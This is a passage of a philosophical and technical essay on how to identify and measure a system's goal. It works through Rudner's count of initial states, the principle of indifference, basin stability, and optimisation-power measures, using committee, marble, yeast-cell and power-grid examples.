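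The count is also a poor measure of persistence, because a state can be reached from most initial states and still be dislodged by a small disturbance. In the resting state, two of the 11 components are active, called Cdh1 and Sic1. Switching off either one, or switching on a third component, MBF, puts the network into another of the seven stationary states. At least three of the 11 possible changes to a single component therefore take the model out of its resting state for good, even though 86 per cent of all initial states lead there.

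Other models of the same cell give different numbers. In *A perturbation approach for refining Boolean models of cell cycle regulation*, the components of Li and colleagues' network no longer all change at the same moment. The seven end states are the same, but the number of initial states leading to each differs slightly. *A checkpoints capturing timing-robust Boolean model of the budding yeast cell cycle* allows two of the components three values each. Of the resulting 4,608 states, 4,323 (94 per cent) lead to the resting state. In all three models, more initial states lead to the resting state than to any other end state, which is all that Rudner's rule requires.

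*Recipes and mechanisms of cellular reprogramming* comes close to applying the rule. It describes a larger yeast network with 56 components. If each is either on or off, the network has about 72 quadrillion states, too many to run one by one. The researchers instead ran the model from a million randomly chosen initial states and defined the cell's resting state as the end state that the most runs reached. They then checked that Cdh1 and Sic1 were active in it, as both should be in a resting cell.

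A sample of a million initial states can estimate an end state's share of the initial states to within about a tenth of a percentage point. It will identify the end state with the greatest s-number unless another end state's s-number is almost as large. A sample is more likely to miss rare end states. In Li and colleagues' network, a random sample of 100 initial states would have about a 95 per cent chance of missing the end state whose s-number is 1.

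### Basins of attraction

An end state's *basin of attraction* is the set of initial states from which the system moves to that end state. In a system with finitely many states, the s-number is the number of states in the basin. But temperature, position and many other variables can take infinitely many values, so there are infinitely many initial states and counting them is no use. The natural replacement for the count is the basin's length, area or volume, depending on how many variables there are.

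A marble sits on a wavy track one metre long, with two dips separated by a ridge. The track lies in thick oil, so the marble creeps downhill from wherever someone puts it and never rolls over the ridge. If the ridge is 30 centimetres from the left end, the left dip's basin is 30 centimetres long and the right dip's is 70. Under the continuous version of Rudner's rule, the marble prefers the right dip.

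Suppose someone extends the left end of the track by 60 centimetres, with the new section sloping down towards the left dip. The left basin is now 90 centimetres long and the preferred end state has switched sides, although the marble behaves as before everywhere on the original track. The result depends on how much of the track the observer includes.

Without the oil, the marble can roll over the ridge if it is moving fast enough, so its state consists of its position and its velocity. The basins are then areas on a graph of position against velocity, and the observer also has to decide which velocities to include. One step in Andrew's procedure is to specify the ranges over which the variables can vary, or are likely to. This step settles which velocities to include only if the system's circumstances suggest a range, and for the marble the likely range depends on who is putting it on the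 track.

### Ties and overlapping candidates

In the committee, 000 and 222 have the same s-number, but this does not matter because 111 has a higher one. A small change in the procedure produces a tie for first place. If members keep their opinions when they all disagree, then 000, 111 and 222 each have an s-number of 7, and each of the six mixed states is an end state with an s-number of 1.

Andrew allows a system to have more than one goal state, so she could say that this committee has three. It is more natural to say that the committee aims at agreement, whatever the figure. As a set, the three states of agreement have an s-number of 21.

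Allowing sets of end states as candidates causes a problem, though. In the original committee, the set {000, 222} has an s-number of 14, while 111 has 13, so by this count the committee prefers an extreme budget to the middle one. The set of all three end states has a higher s-number still, because every initial state leads to one of them. The observer therefore has to choose the candidates before counting, and the rule doesn't specify how.

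The same difficulty keeps Rudner from fully answering the question Nagel left open. Two of the candidate goals for the walker on the hill were a narrower and a wider range of core temperature. Every initial state that brings the walker into the narrower range also brings him into the wider one, so the wider range can never have the lower s-number. If two descriptions always apply together, as a certain body temperature and a certain density of the blood nearly do, their s-numbers are the same. Rudner's rule can choose between end states that exclude one another, such as the two dips in the track, but most of the walker's candidate goals don't exclude one another.

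### When to stop watching

An observer also has to decide how long to let each run continue. When Li and colleagues gave their resting cell the signal to divide, the model took 12 steps to return to rest. After five steps, it was in the phase between copying its DNA and separating its chromosomes. An observer who stopped every run after five steps would have recorded many cells in states they were only passing through.

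Waiting longer can also change the answer. Suppose the committee keeps meeting every year after it has agreed, and every tenth year it cuts the agreed budget by one level until it reaches the lowest. After the first meeting, the s-numbers of 000, 111 and 222 are 7, 13 and 7. Ten years later they are 20, 7 and 0, and after another ten years all 27 initial states have led to 000. On a strict definition of "end state", only the last count is correct, because the committee does not stay at 111. But an observer who watched for nine years would have good reason to think it did.

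A real yeast cell does not stay at rest either. It divides again when it has grown large enough, and it comes to rest in the model only because Li and colleagues give the signal once. Division has no s-number because the cell only passes through it, so it is not an end state, even though many people would say that if a yeast cell aims at anything, it aims at dividing.

### Death, decay and other sinks

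Some states are easy to enter but impossible to leave, such as death, a flat battery, a bankrupt firm or a ruined house. These are often called *sink* states, and they tend to have very large basins because a complicated thing can break in many more ways than it can work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a body recovers if its core temperature starts anywhere from 28 to 41 degrees and dies otherwise. Counting in whole degrees from 0 to 60, there are 61 initial states, of which 14 lead back to a normal temperature and 47 lead to death. By Rudner's rule, the body prefers death to a normal temperature by more than three to one. If the observer waits a century, all 61 states lead to death.

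Andrew notes in her thesis that a sudden jump in one of a system's variables may be critical enough to signify "system collapse", though it may also be how the system survives a severe stress. But the s-number does not distinguish a collapse from a success, because it reflects only where the system ends up.

One reply is to count only initial states in which the system is in working order. For the body, this means starting between 28 and 41 degrees, so all 14 initial states lead to normal temperature and none to death. But the observer then has to know what working order is, and for a body, that is close to already knowing that the goal is to stay alive. The restriction also excludes initial states that really occur, since people do fall into icy water. The observer could instead give the deadly initial states less weight because they are rare, but then the number of initial states alone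 no longer determines which goal to attribute.

A better reply is that an observer could discard every end state that does not meet Nagel's conditions and apply Rudner's rule to the rest. Death does not meet them, because no change in a single variable would end it. A corpse that warms up or cools down is still dead. The flat battery and the ruined house fail for similar reasons. Andrew's procedure also begins with a test for goal-directedness, but she applies it to the system as a whole. A body that regulates its temperature passes that test even though death still has the greatest s-number, so the observer has to test each end state separately.

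Even then, some unwanted states remain. Li and colleagues ran their full network with one *checkpoint* active at a time. A checkpoint is a control that halts the cell until some condition is met. With only the cell-size checkpoint active, 90.8 per cent of initial states led to the cell halting there, and with only the DNA-damage checkpoint active, 99.8 per cent did. By this measure, a yeast cell is even more strongly drawn to halting with damaged DNA than to its ordinary resting state. It would be odd to call this halt the cell's aim, since it exists to let the cell repair the damage and carry on.

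Engineers build halts of this kind too, and some pass Nagel's test. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically enters a safe mode, in which it stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. If something pushes it out of position, it turns itself back, so it actively maintains this state. Most combinations of values its variables could take include a fault, so safe mode may well have the greatest s-number, even if the spacecraft is on its way to Saturn.

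## The assumption that initial states are equally probable

A great many combinations of a spacecraft's variables involve a fault, but faults are rare. Rudner's count gives every initial state the same weight, so it cannot reflect this rarity. According to Andrew, Rudner recognised that a greater s-number (the number of initial states leading to an end state) shows a preference only if every initial state is equally likely. Andrew doubts that many goal-directed systems satisfy this *equiprobability assumption*.

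### Why the count needs the assumption

The argument has five steps:

1. A system prefers the end state E₁ to E₂ if, in the long run, it arrives at E₁ more often.
2. Each initial state leads to exactly one end state. The system therefore arrives at E exactly as often as it starts in one of the initial states that lead to E.
3. The s-number of E is the number of those initial states, whatever the frequency of each.
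4. So the s-numbers are certain to put the end states in the right order only if all the initial states are equally probable.
5. In most goal-directed systems they are not.

The probability of E is the sum of p(i) over all initial states i that lead to E. If there are N initial states and each has probability 1/N, this sum is s(E)/N, so the end state with the greatest s-number is also the most probable.

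Step 1 relies on a footnote in which Andrew defines probability as long-run relative frequency, not as the degree to which evidence confirms a theory. Step 2 assumes what she and Rudner call a deterministic theory, from which one can deduce a single later state for each initial state. Andrew expects most social theories to have statistical laws, under which a given condition leads to a given result only with some probability. She does not think that this prevents a theory from being deterministic. But if the laws allow one initial state to lead to several end states, the s-number has no definite value, although each end state still has a probability.

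Andrew does not argue for step 5, but it is easy to support. A run usually starts wherever the previous one, or the latest disturbance, left the system. A committee that agreed on the middle budget last year is unlikely to start this year with all three members wanting the highest. Small differences in probability also multiply when there are many variables. Treating the 2,048 states of Li and colleagues' yeast network as equally likely means treating each of the 11 components as active half the time, independently of the others. If each component were instead twice as likely to be inactive as active, the state with all components inactive would be 2,048 times as probable as the state with all active.

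Biologists sometimes treat the share of initial states that lead to an outcome as evidence that the outcome is likely. *A checkpoints capturing timing-robust Boolean model of the budding yeast cell cycle* reports that 94 per cent of the initial states lead to the resting state, and concludes that a cell will be in that state under normal conditions. This may well be true, but the percentage supports it only if normal conditions produce the initial states about equally often, or at least do not favour the other 6 per cent.

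### Reversing the committee's preference

The committee from the previous section chooses a low (0), middle (1) or high (2) budget by majority vote, and adopts the middle one if all three members disagree. Suppose each member independently favours the low budget with probability 0.6, the middle with probability 0.2 and the high with probability 0.2.

The committee ends at 000 if at least two members favour the low budget. All three do with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, for a total of 0.648. The committee ends at 111 if at least two members favour the middle budget (probability 0.104) or if all three favour different budgets (probability 6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.144), for a total of 0.248.

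| End state | s-number | Probability if all 27 initial states are equally likely | Probability if each member favours the low budget with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 7 | 25.9% | 64.8% |
| 111 | 13 | 48.1% | 24.8% |
| 222 | 7 | 25.9% | 10.4% |

The committee now adopts the low budget in almost two meetings out of three, although the middle budget's s-number is still nearly twice as large. A much smaller bias is enough to make the low budget the most common outcome. If the other two budgets remain equally popular, this happens once each member favours the low budget with a probability of about 0.44, compared with one third under equal weights. Below that figure the committee still adopts the middle budget most often, so equal probability guarantees the right order but is not necessary for it.

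Someone could defend Rudner by giving up step 1 and saying that to prefer an end state is to reach it from a wide range of starting points, however rarely some of them occur. A lifeboat that rights itself from any angle is better at righting itself than one that does so from half of them, even if neither has ever capsized. The committee would then prefer the middle budget because 13 is more than 7, and the members' actual opinions would be irrelevant. This is a reasonable meaning of "tendency", but it requires the number of initial states to be a fact about the committee.

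### Splitting one value in two

Suppose that a member who wants the low budget may prefer to save on travel (0a) or on equipment (0b). The meetings are the same as before, but the secretary, who used to write down 0 for both, now records the difference. Whenever at least two members want a low budget of either kind, the committee adopts it and saves on travel, so the end state is all-0a.

Each member's opinion now has four possible values, so the committee has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 initial states. Of these, 32 lead to the low budget, 22 to the middle one and 10 to the high one. The committee's preferred end state has changed because the secretary keeps more detailed notes. If the secretary had split the high budget instead, 32 initial states would have led to the high one.

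A less detailed record also changes the counts. If the secretary writes down only how many members favour each of the three original budgets, there are 10 initial states. Four lead to the middle budget and three to each of the others, so the ratio of states leading to the middle budget to states leading to either alternative falls from 13:7 to 4:3.

Ignoring distinctions that make no difference to what the system does solves the problem only when they have no effect at all. Travel and equipment would then count as one value, since exchanging them never affects the outcome, but they would be separate values again if arguments about equipment made the meeting a minute longer. If the observer instead ignores every difference that does not affect the end state, all the initial states that lead to the same end state merge into one, and each end state has an s-number of 1.

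Giving the 64 states equal weight means assuming that each member favours a low budget half the time, whereas with the original 27 states, equal weighting meant assuming that each did so a third of the time. An observer who chooses how to describe the states therefore also makes an assumption about probability, even without intending to.

### The principle of indifference

Rudner's assumption is a case of the *principle of indifference*, under which several alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to expect one more than another. John Maynard Keynes, who was critical of the principle, gave it this name, but the idea was already part of the classical theory of probability that Abraham de Moivre and Pierre-Simon Laplace championed (*Interpretations of Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). If a prize is behind one of three doors, the principle gives each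 door a probability of one third, which few people would dispute. Some researchers who measure the goal-directedness of AI agents use the same principle when they draw reward functions (rules that give each state or action a number) uniformly at random.

Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the principle can contradict itself when there are infinitely many possibilities. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and nothing else is known about them. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible one square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, out of a possible one cubic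 foot, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8. These are three different probabilities for the same event, and ignorance gives no reason to spread the probability evenly over length instead of area or volume.

The same thing can happen to a basin of attraction. Suppose a marble rests in the left-hand dip of a track and someone flicks it to the right at up to one metre per second. If it starts faster than 0.6 metres per second, it gets over the ridge and settles in the right-hand dip. If all speeds are equally likely, it returns to the left-hand dip 60 per cent of the time. But an observer could describe the flick by its energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed. The marble needs 0.36 of the maximum energy to cross, so if all energies are equally likely, it returns only 36 per cent of the time. The right-hand dip is now the more likely end state, although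 the range of flicks is the same.

The committee example shows that the difficulty also arises in finite cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terrence Fine's objection that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities depending on which of these it is applied to.

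Physicists have met this problem with particles. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states. If we distinguish the particles, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the particles again share a state in two. If the arrangements are equally probable, the probability of sharing a state is 1/2 on the first count and 2/3 on the second. Photons follow the second count, and electrons follow a third, in which they never share a state. According to the encyclopedia, no known particles follow the first. Pure reasoning could not have shown which arrangements to treat as equally probable, and the same is presumably true of committees.

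The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring that two problems receive the same probabilities if we have the same knowledge about both. For instance, if changing the units or moving the origin leaves our knowledge unchanged, the probabilities must not change either. Sometimes only one assignment meets all such requirements. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* argues that Jaynes's solution fails. It adds that the general strategy of looking for a uniquely correct version of the problem may be impossible to refute, but that there is no reason to think it can succeed. The encyclopedia, however, suggests that the principle may be safe within limits. Rudner's rule is hard to keep within those limits, because an investigator of an unfamiliar system usually has several reasonable lists of variables and no symmetry like that of the three doors.

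### Weighting by observed frequency

An observer could instead give each initial state the probability with which it actually occurs. The result then doesn't depend on how the observer describes the states. If each member of the committee wants the travel saving with probability 0.3 and the equipment saving with probability 0.3, the low budget still wins in 64.8 per cent of meetings, because splitting a value leaves its total probability unchanged. The observer can also describe a flick by speed or by energy and get the same result, as long as they know how often the marble receives each flick.

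The drawback of using observed frequencies is that we may credit the system with what its surroundings do. A parcel stays on whichever shelf someone puts it on. If the staff put nine parcels out of ten on the bottom shelf, a parcel is most likely to end up there, even though it does nothing to bring that about. Similarly, the low budget's 64.8 per cent is due partly to the committee's voting rule and partly to whoever appointed members who like low budgets.

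One could try to separate the two by comparing where runs start with where they end. The committee starts at 000 in 21.6 per cent of meetings and ends there in 64.8 per cent. It starts at 111 in 0.8 per cent and ends there in 24.8 per cent. The share of meetings at the low budget rises by more percentage points (43.2 against 24), but the share at the middle budget rises by a larger factor (31 against 3). Either comparison correctly shows no change for the parcels, but for the committee the observer has to decide which one measures a preference.

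Andrew discusses a related case, in which someone ensures that a system's variancy covers every condition likely to occur. An engineer can do this by building a machine that copes with a wide range of conditions, and an experimenter can do it with a much less capable system by allowing only a narrow range. Both systems succeed every time. Andrew thinks that explaining the behaviour by its goal is unnecessary in such cases, since the engineer or experimenter already knows what caused the result. Outside a laboratory, however, an observer may not know that something has kept the conditions narrow.

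An observer can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much the system itself contributes to its initial states. For example, a person's core temperature is near 37 degrees at the start of almost any period of observation, mostly because the body keeps it there. An observer could wrongly attribute this to the surroundings. To avoid both mistakes, observers have to know what produced the initial states, which they cannot infer from the frequencies alone.

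### Looking for a natural measure

For some systems, equal probability is a physical fact. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that each face will be equally likely. If a machine drops marbles evenly along a track, the length of each basin is the right measure of how often a marble will arrive in each dip, because of the way the machine works. If a child places the marbles by hand, the justification for using length would have to come from the child's habits.

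For particles moving without friction, volume in positions and momenta might seem a natural measure of a set of states, whatever starts the system off, because it stays the same as the particles move. This would be a reason to describe the marble by its momentum, and so by its speed, instead of its energy. But Rudner wanted a measure for systems that come to rest in an end state, and the argument fails for these because friction brings a whole basin of different states to a single one, which does not preserve volume. The argument would not apply to most social variables either, since no law of motion assigns volumes to variables such as Andrew's "sacred or profane".

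### Basin stability

Another option is to state which disturbances are being considered and how probable each is. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) does this with a measure called *basin stability*. The usual measure of a state's stability is how quickly the system recovers from a very small disturbance. Basin stability instead estimates how likely the system is to recover from a disturbance that may be large.

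Let B be the basin of attraction of a state, and let Q be a region of possible initial states that the investigator chooses. The basin stability of the state is

S = Vol(B ∩ Q) / Vol(Q),

the share of Q's volume that lies in the basin. To estimate it, Menck and colleagues draw T initial states uniformly at random from Q, run the model from each and count the number M that arrive at the state. The estimate is M/T, with a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/T), which is less than 0.023 for 500 runs.

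A simplified model of the Amazon rainforest illustrates the idea. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain. If forest cover stays above a critical level, the forest grows back after a loss, but below that level the remaining trees die and the land becomes savanna. The critical level rises as the climate becomes drier. In the model, this does not affect how fast the forest recovers from a small loss, so the usual analysis gives no warning, but basin stability falls because the forest's basin shrinks.

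Suppose, with invented figures, that the forest normally covers 80 per cent of the land and the critical level is 60 per cent. If Q includes every level of cover from 0 to 100 per cent, the forest has a basin stability of 0.4 and the savanna 0.6. By the continuous version of Rudner's rule, the land would prefer to be savanna. But if fires and clearances never remove more than a tenth of the land's cover before the forest has recovered, the forest always grows back. Its basin stability is then 1, and both 0.4 and 1 are correct for the disturbances they assume.

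Menck and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "contains no information on the external perturbations" that may affect a system, and they suggest combining it with a non-uniform distribution of disturbances. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) describes basin stability and related measures in these terms, as the probability that a system remains in a basin given a distribution of perturbations. If ρ(x) is the probability density of the initial state x, the general formula is

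S(E) = ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken over the basin of E.

When ρ is uniform over Q, this formula becomes Menck and colleagues' formula. When the states are a finite list and equally likely, a sum replaces the integral and the result is Rudner's count divided by the number of states. With the unequal probabilities used earlier, the result is 0.648 for the low budget. The formula's advantage over the bare count is that readers can see the weighting and disagree with it.

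Menck and colleagues mainly apply basin stability to networks of oscillators, which they treat as simplified models of brains and power grids. They study the end state in which all the oscillators move together, and find that its basin stability is lower in networks with more random connections. They do not use the measure to find out what a system is aiming at. They chose Q partly so that the results would be large enough to estimate accurately, and a different choice made no qualitative difference to the comparison. That is good enough for comparing one end state across many networks, but in a comparison of two end states within one network, a change in Q could directly raise the basin stability of one and lower that of the other.

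Researchers who study power grids explicitly choose the end state in advance. *How Network Topology Affects the Strength of Dangerous* (2024) relates basin stability to the basin of the "desirable attractor", which for a grid is the state in which all the generators run at the same frequency. *Power grid stability under perturbation of single nodes* (2018) uses an unusually well-supported range of disturbances, up to 1 hertz above or below the synchronous frequency, and notes that even in the European blackout of 2006 the largest deviations were about that size. This evidence justifies the width of the range, but the range is still centred on the state that engineers want the grid to keep.

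One could treat all candidates alike by disturbing the system from each end state in turn. Consider a marble on a track covered in thick oil, with two dips 50 centimetres apart and a ridge 15 centimetres from the nearer one. If someone moves the marble at most 10 centimetres from either dip, it always returns to that dip, so both dips have a basin stability of 1. This shows that the marble stays in either state once it is there, but it does not show which state the marble prefers.

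### Whether the weighting can come before the goal

An observer can sometimes justify a weighting without knowing the goal. To identify the goal of a heated room, for example, the observer could collect thirty years of outdoor temperatures and a record of when people open the windows. These data do not depend on the thermostat's setting or on whether there is a thermostat. If several reasonable weightings give the same end state the highest probability, the observer does not have to choose between them.

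But such a weighting only predicts where a system will usually end up. If the observer watches a living body for long enough, every realistic weighting predicts death. A room that stays at 20 degrees because the rooms next door are heated may get the same prediction as one with a working thermostat. To tell them apart, the observer has to see what happens when the neighbours turn their heating off, even if they have never done so. A weighting based on past records gives that condition almost no weight, but the observer would learn more from one trial of it than from another hundred ordinary mornings.

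The choice of trials therefore depends on the candidate goals. Andrew says that to study the conditions under which a system reaches its goal, the goal must be known, "or at least specified for test". Specifying it for test is enough here. An observer who suspects that the room's control device responds to dampness can run a humidifier and see whether the temperature moves, without first deciding that it does respond to dampness. This method needs no probabilities for the initial states, but the observer can no longer hope, as Rudner did, to find the goal by counting.

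## Degrees of goal-directedness and the size of the goal state

Andrew wanted an account in which a system could tend towards a goal state that does not have the greatest s-number (Rudner's count of the initial states that lead to an end state). She defined a system's *degree of goal-directedness* as the probability that it keeps or reaches a state when one of its variables changes.

### The probability of compensation

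Andrew gives two versions of the measure. In the first, the system is in G at time t and one of its variables changes. The degree of goal-directedness is the probability p that the other variables take new values that leave the system in G at a later time t₁. In the second, the system is outside G and one variable has taken a certain value. Here p is the probability that the other variables take values that, together with that value, put the system in G at t₁.

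Andrew describes a state by the "sum" of its variables, but she cannot mean ordinary addition, because the different committee states 012 and 111 both add up to 3, and the values "sacred" and "profane" cannot be added. The test is whether the new combination of values counts as G.

The first version turns Nagel's idea of compensation into a number. If a walker's body returns to its original temperature after 99 of 100 climbs, its degree of goal-directedness with respect to that temperature is 0.99 for climbs of that kind. Taken literally, Andrew's wording requires variables other than the disturbed one to adjust, as the walker's skin does when his muscles produce more heat. In the three-member committee, which follows the majority and takes the middle budget if all three disagree, a lone dissenter adjusts instead. The measure fits the committee only if it is loosened to mean the probability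 that the system returns to G, whichever variable changes.

Suppose the committee has agreed on the low budget (000) and one member changes his mind before the next meeting. The other two outvote him and the committee returns to 000. The same happens at 111 and 222, so p is 1 for all three end states and we cannot use the measure to choose between them.

They respond differently to a larger disturbance. Suppose two members each switch at random to one of the budgets they did not favour before. From 111, half the time one switches to low and the other to high, so all three members disagree and the committee adopts the middle budget again. From 000, either the two switchers agree and outvote the third member, or all three disagree and the committee moves to 111. It therefore never returns to 000, and for similar reasons a committee that starts at 222 never returns there.

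| Agreed budget | Return after one member switches | Return after two switch | Return after all three switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | always | never | never |
| 111 | always | half the time | never |
| 222 | always | never | never |

The figure of one half assumes that each switch is equally likely to go either way. If each member who leaves the middle budget chooses the low one with probability 0.9, the two go opposite ways only 18 per cent of the time. If they discuss it beforehand and always move together, the committee never returns to 111 either. But 000 and 222 never rank ahead of 111, whatever the probabilities, so the ranking is more robust here than Rudner's was. The lead of 111 may still be small. If nine in ten disturbances affect one member and the rest affect two, p is 0.95 for 111 and 0.9 for each of the others.

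The version for reaching G is closer to Rudner's count than it looks. A committee that starts in a randomly chosen state outside 111 has a 12 in 26 chance of reaching 111, and 12 is one less than the s-number of 111. Andrew's extra condition, that one variable has a certain value, can change how the goal states rank. If the first member starts by favouring the low budget, the committee reaches 000 from four of the eight possible starting states outside 000, but reaches 111 from only three of the nine outside 111.

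Both versions grade a G that someone has already proposed. An observer could compute p for every possible G and attribute the one with the highest p, but this method has an immediate problem.

### Goals that are too wide

The set "000, 111 or 222" scores 1 on both versions of Andrew's measure, whatever the disturbance, because every meeting ends in agreement. The set of all possible states also scores 1, for the committee and for any other system, including a stone. Adding states to a target never makes the system less likely to end up in it, so an observer who looks only for a high probability will tend to attribute goals that exclude nothing.

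Nagel's conditions rule out "some state or other" as a goal because no change in a single variable can take a system out of it. They ruled out death for the same reason. But "000, 111 or 222" meets the conditions, because one member's switch breaks the committee's agreement and the vote restores it.

Members who mostly want the meeting to end could reasonably aim to agree on any figure, so a rule that always chose the narrowest candidate goal would also be wrong. The observer needs a penalty for wider goals that other considerations can outweigh.

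### Optimisation power

One such measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay on how to quantify intelligence. By optimisation he means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Given the ranking, one counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred and asks how likely a random selection was to do as well. If there are N possible outcomes, and n of them rank at least as high as the actual one, then

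optimisation power = log₂(N/n) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of measures of this kind, gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the optimisation power is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

We can apply this measure to a candidate goal G by ranking all the states in G equal first and all the others equal last. If the goal is 111, a committee that ends at 111 has hit the only target state out of 27, which scores log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. If the goal is "000, 111 or 222", the target has three states, and the same result scores log₂ (27/3) = 3.17 bits. If the goal includes all 27 states, it scores 0 bits.

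These figures are based on the assumption that all 27 states are equally likely to arise by chance, which is as doubtful here as it was for Rudner. Yudkowsky allows any measure that describes how probable the outcomes would be without optimisation. If we use the biased members from the earlier example, who each favour the low budget with probability 0.6, then all three ending at the low budget (000) counts as 2.2 bits. All three ending at the middle budget (111) counts as 7.0 bits, because that would rarely happen without a meeting.

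A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default is most of the problem. Getting a taco takes many more bits in a desert than in Berkeley because tacos are rarer in deserts, and one has to know this before the measure is useful. The commenter also objects that the measure leaves out effort. Pressing a button that produces the best possible world is as easy as pressing the one beside it that produces a taco, but the first counts as far more optimisation.

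We can't choose between 000, 111 and 222 by narrowness alone either, since each is one state in 27. If someone attends a single meeting that ends at 222 and then declares that 222 was the goal, the committee scores the full 4.75 bits. *Defining optimization*, a web page on open problems in the theory of agents, calls such goals "trivial optimization targets", because whatever a system does, one can declare that it was optimising for exactly that. It says the problem is not a serious threat and that a good definition should clear it up.

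Yudkowsky answers with the case of a coin that someone flips 30 times. How does one know that a mind did not want that exact string of heads and tails? His test is whether supposing a goal shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal. Naming one string of 30 flips takes 30 bits, which is all that the supposition saves, so there is no gain unless it also helps to predict later flips. Likewise, naming 222 as the committee's goal costs 4.75 bits and saves 4.75 at the first meeting. If the next few meetings end at 111, the supposition has been a waste. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure for AI agents, also scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour.)

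Yudkowsky thinks that talk of optimisation is worthwhile when we cannot predict the steps a system will take after we disturb it, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Predicting the outcome is not enough on its own. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to add that it wants to. On this view, a marble in a bowl has no goal for anyone who can work out how it will roll.

### Trading narrowness against reliability

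Yudkowsky's formula scores one outcome, but the committee ends up in different states on different occasions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles this by averaging optimisation power over the possible outcomes. With the simple ranking used above, an outcome outside G scores zero, so the average is p × log₂(N/n), where p is the probability of ending in G.

An equally natural method is to divide p by n/N, the share of all states that belong to G. The result is how many times more often the system ends in G than a randomly chosen state would be in G. The table shows the results of both methods for the committee, with all 27 initial states equally likely.

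| Candidate goal | Probability of ending there | Bits for a hit | Probability × bits | Times more often than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 48.1% | 4.75 | 2.29 | 13 |
| 000 | 25.9% | 4.75 | 1.23 | 7 |
| 000 or 222 | 51.9% | 3.75 | 1.95 | 7 |
| 000 or 111 | 74.1% | 3.75 | 2.78 | 10 |
| 000, 111 or 222 | 100% | 3.17 | **3.17** | 9 |
| any state | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods rank "any state" last. Both also rank 111 above "000 or 222", which Rudner's count did not do once the candidates included sets. But multiplying by bits selects agreement as the goal, while comparing with chance selects the middle budget.

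The disagreement is about how much reliability a narrower target is worth. One can make this exchange rate explicit by scoring each candidate as

log₂(N/n) + λ log₂ p,

where λ is the number of doublings in the size of the target that cost as much as one halving of the probability of hitting it. When λ is 1, this ranks candidates in the same order as the last column of the table, and 111 wins. When λ is 2, agreement wins. The change comes at about 1.5. Nothing in the committee's behaviour determines λ, and an observer could watch it for a century without finding out.

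When λ is 1 and the initial states are equally likely, the figure in the last column is the average s-number of the states in G. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no set of states can score higher than the best single state. An observer using this method could therefore never conclude that a body aims at a range of temperatures, unless several temperatures tie for the highest s-number.

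The room that is near 20 degrees every morning raises the same difficulty. Suppose the observer considers 32 whole-degree temperatures possible. The room is at exactly 20 on half of the mornings, between 19 and 21 on 90 per cent, and between 18 and 22 on all of them. Multiplying each success rate by bits gives 2.5, 3.1 and 2.7, so the goal is 19 to 21. Dividing each success rate by the chance rate gives 16, 9.6 and 6.4, so the goal is exactly 20. The multiplying method also depends on how many temperatures the observer considers possible. Allowing 1,024 adds five bits to each candidate, which makes reliability matter more, and the goal becomes 18 to 22.

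A simple hit-or-miss ranking also treats 17 degrees and 5 degrees as equally bad. One could instead score outcomes by how good they are, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds no satisfactory way to do this in bits. One candidate measure changes if someone adds a terrible outcome that could never occur. Another changes if all the scores are doubled, although doubling them doesn't change the preferences. According to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a bare ranking of states only lets one score a system's whole run over time by some quantile, such as its worst moment or its median, and the choice of quantile is another free parameter.

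### Small targets and wide basins

Optimisation power compares the target with all possible outcomes, whereas Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) compares the target with the states from which the system reaches it. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction into a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

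His first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the answer still comes out as 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if this happened. A sealed chamber with builders, materials and a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't qualify, because although they always come to rest, moving one of them changes where they stop.

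Comparing the target with the basin rules out "some state or other" as a goal, because that target includes every state the system could have started from. Flint applies the same reasoning to a bottle cap, an example Daniel Filan raised against some definitions of optimisation. The cap confines the water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy. But the water started in the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

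He also considers the universe as a whole, which is drifting towards maximum disorder. Nearly all possible arrangements are disordered, so the target is nearly as large as the basin, and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimising system. Requiring the target to be small relative to the basin helps exclude the sink states that Rudner's count favoured, because a system can be ruined in many ways. It does not exclude a spacecraft's safe mode, which is a narrow state.

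Flint's definition allows several candidate targets for the committee. The states 111 and 000 and the set of all three states of agreement are each smaller than their basins, and the committee recovers to each target from disturbances that stay within its basin. The definition sets no limit on how large a "small" target may be and gives no rule for choosing among the candidates that qualify.

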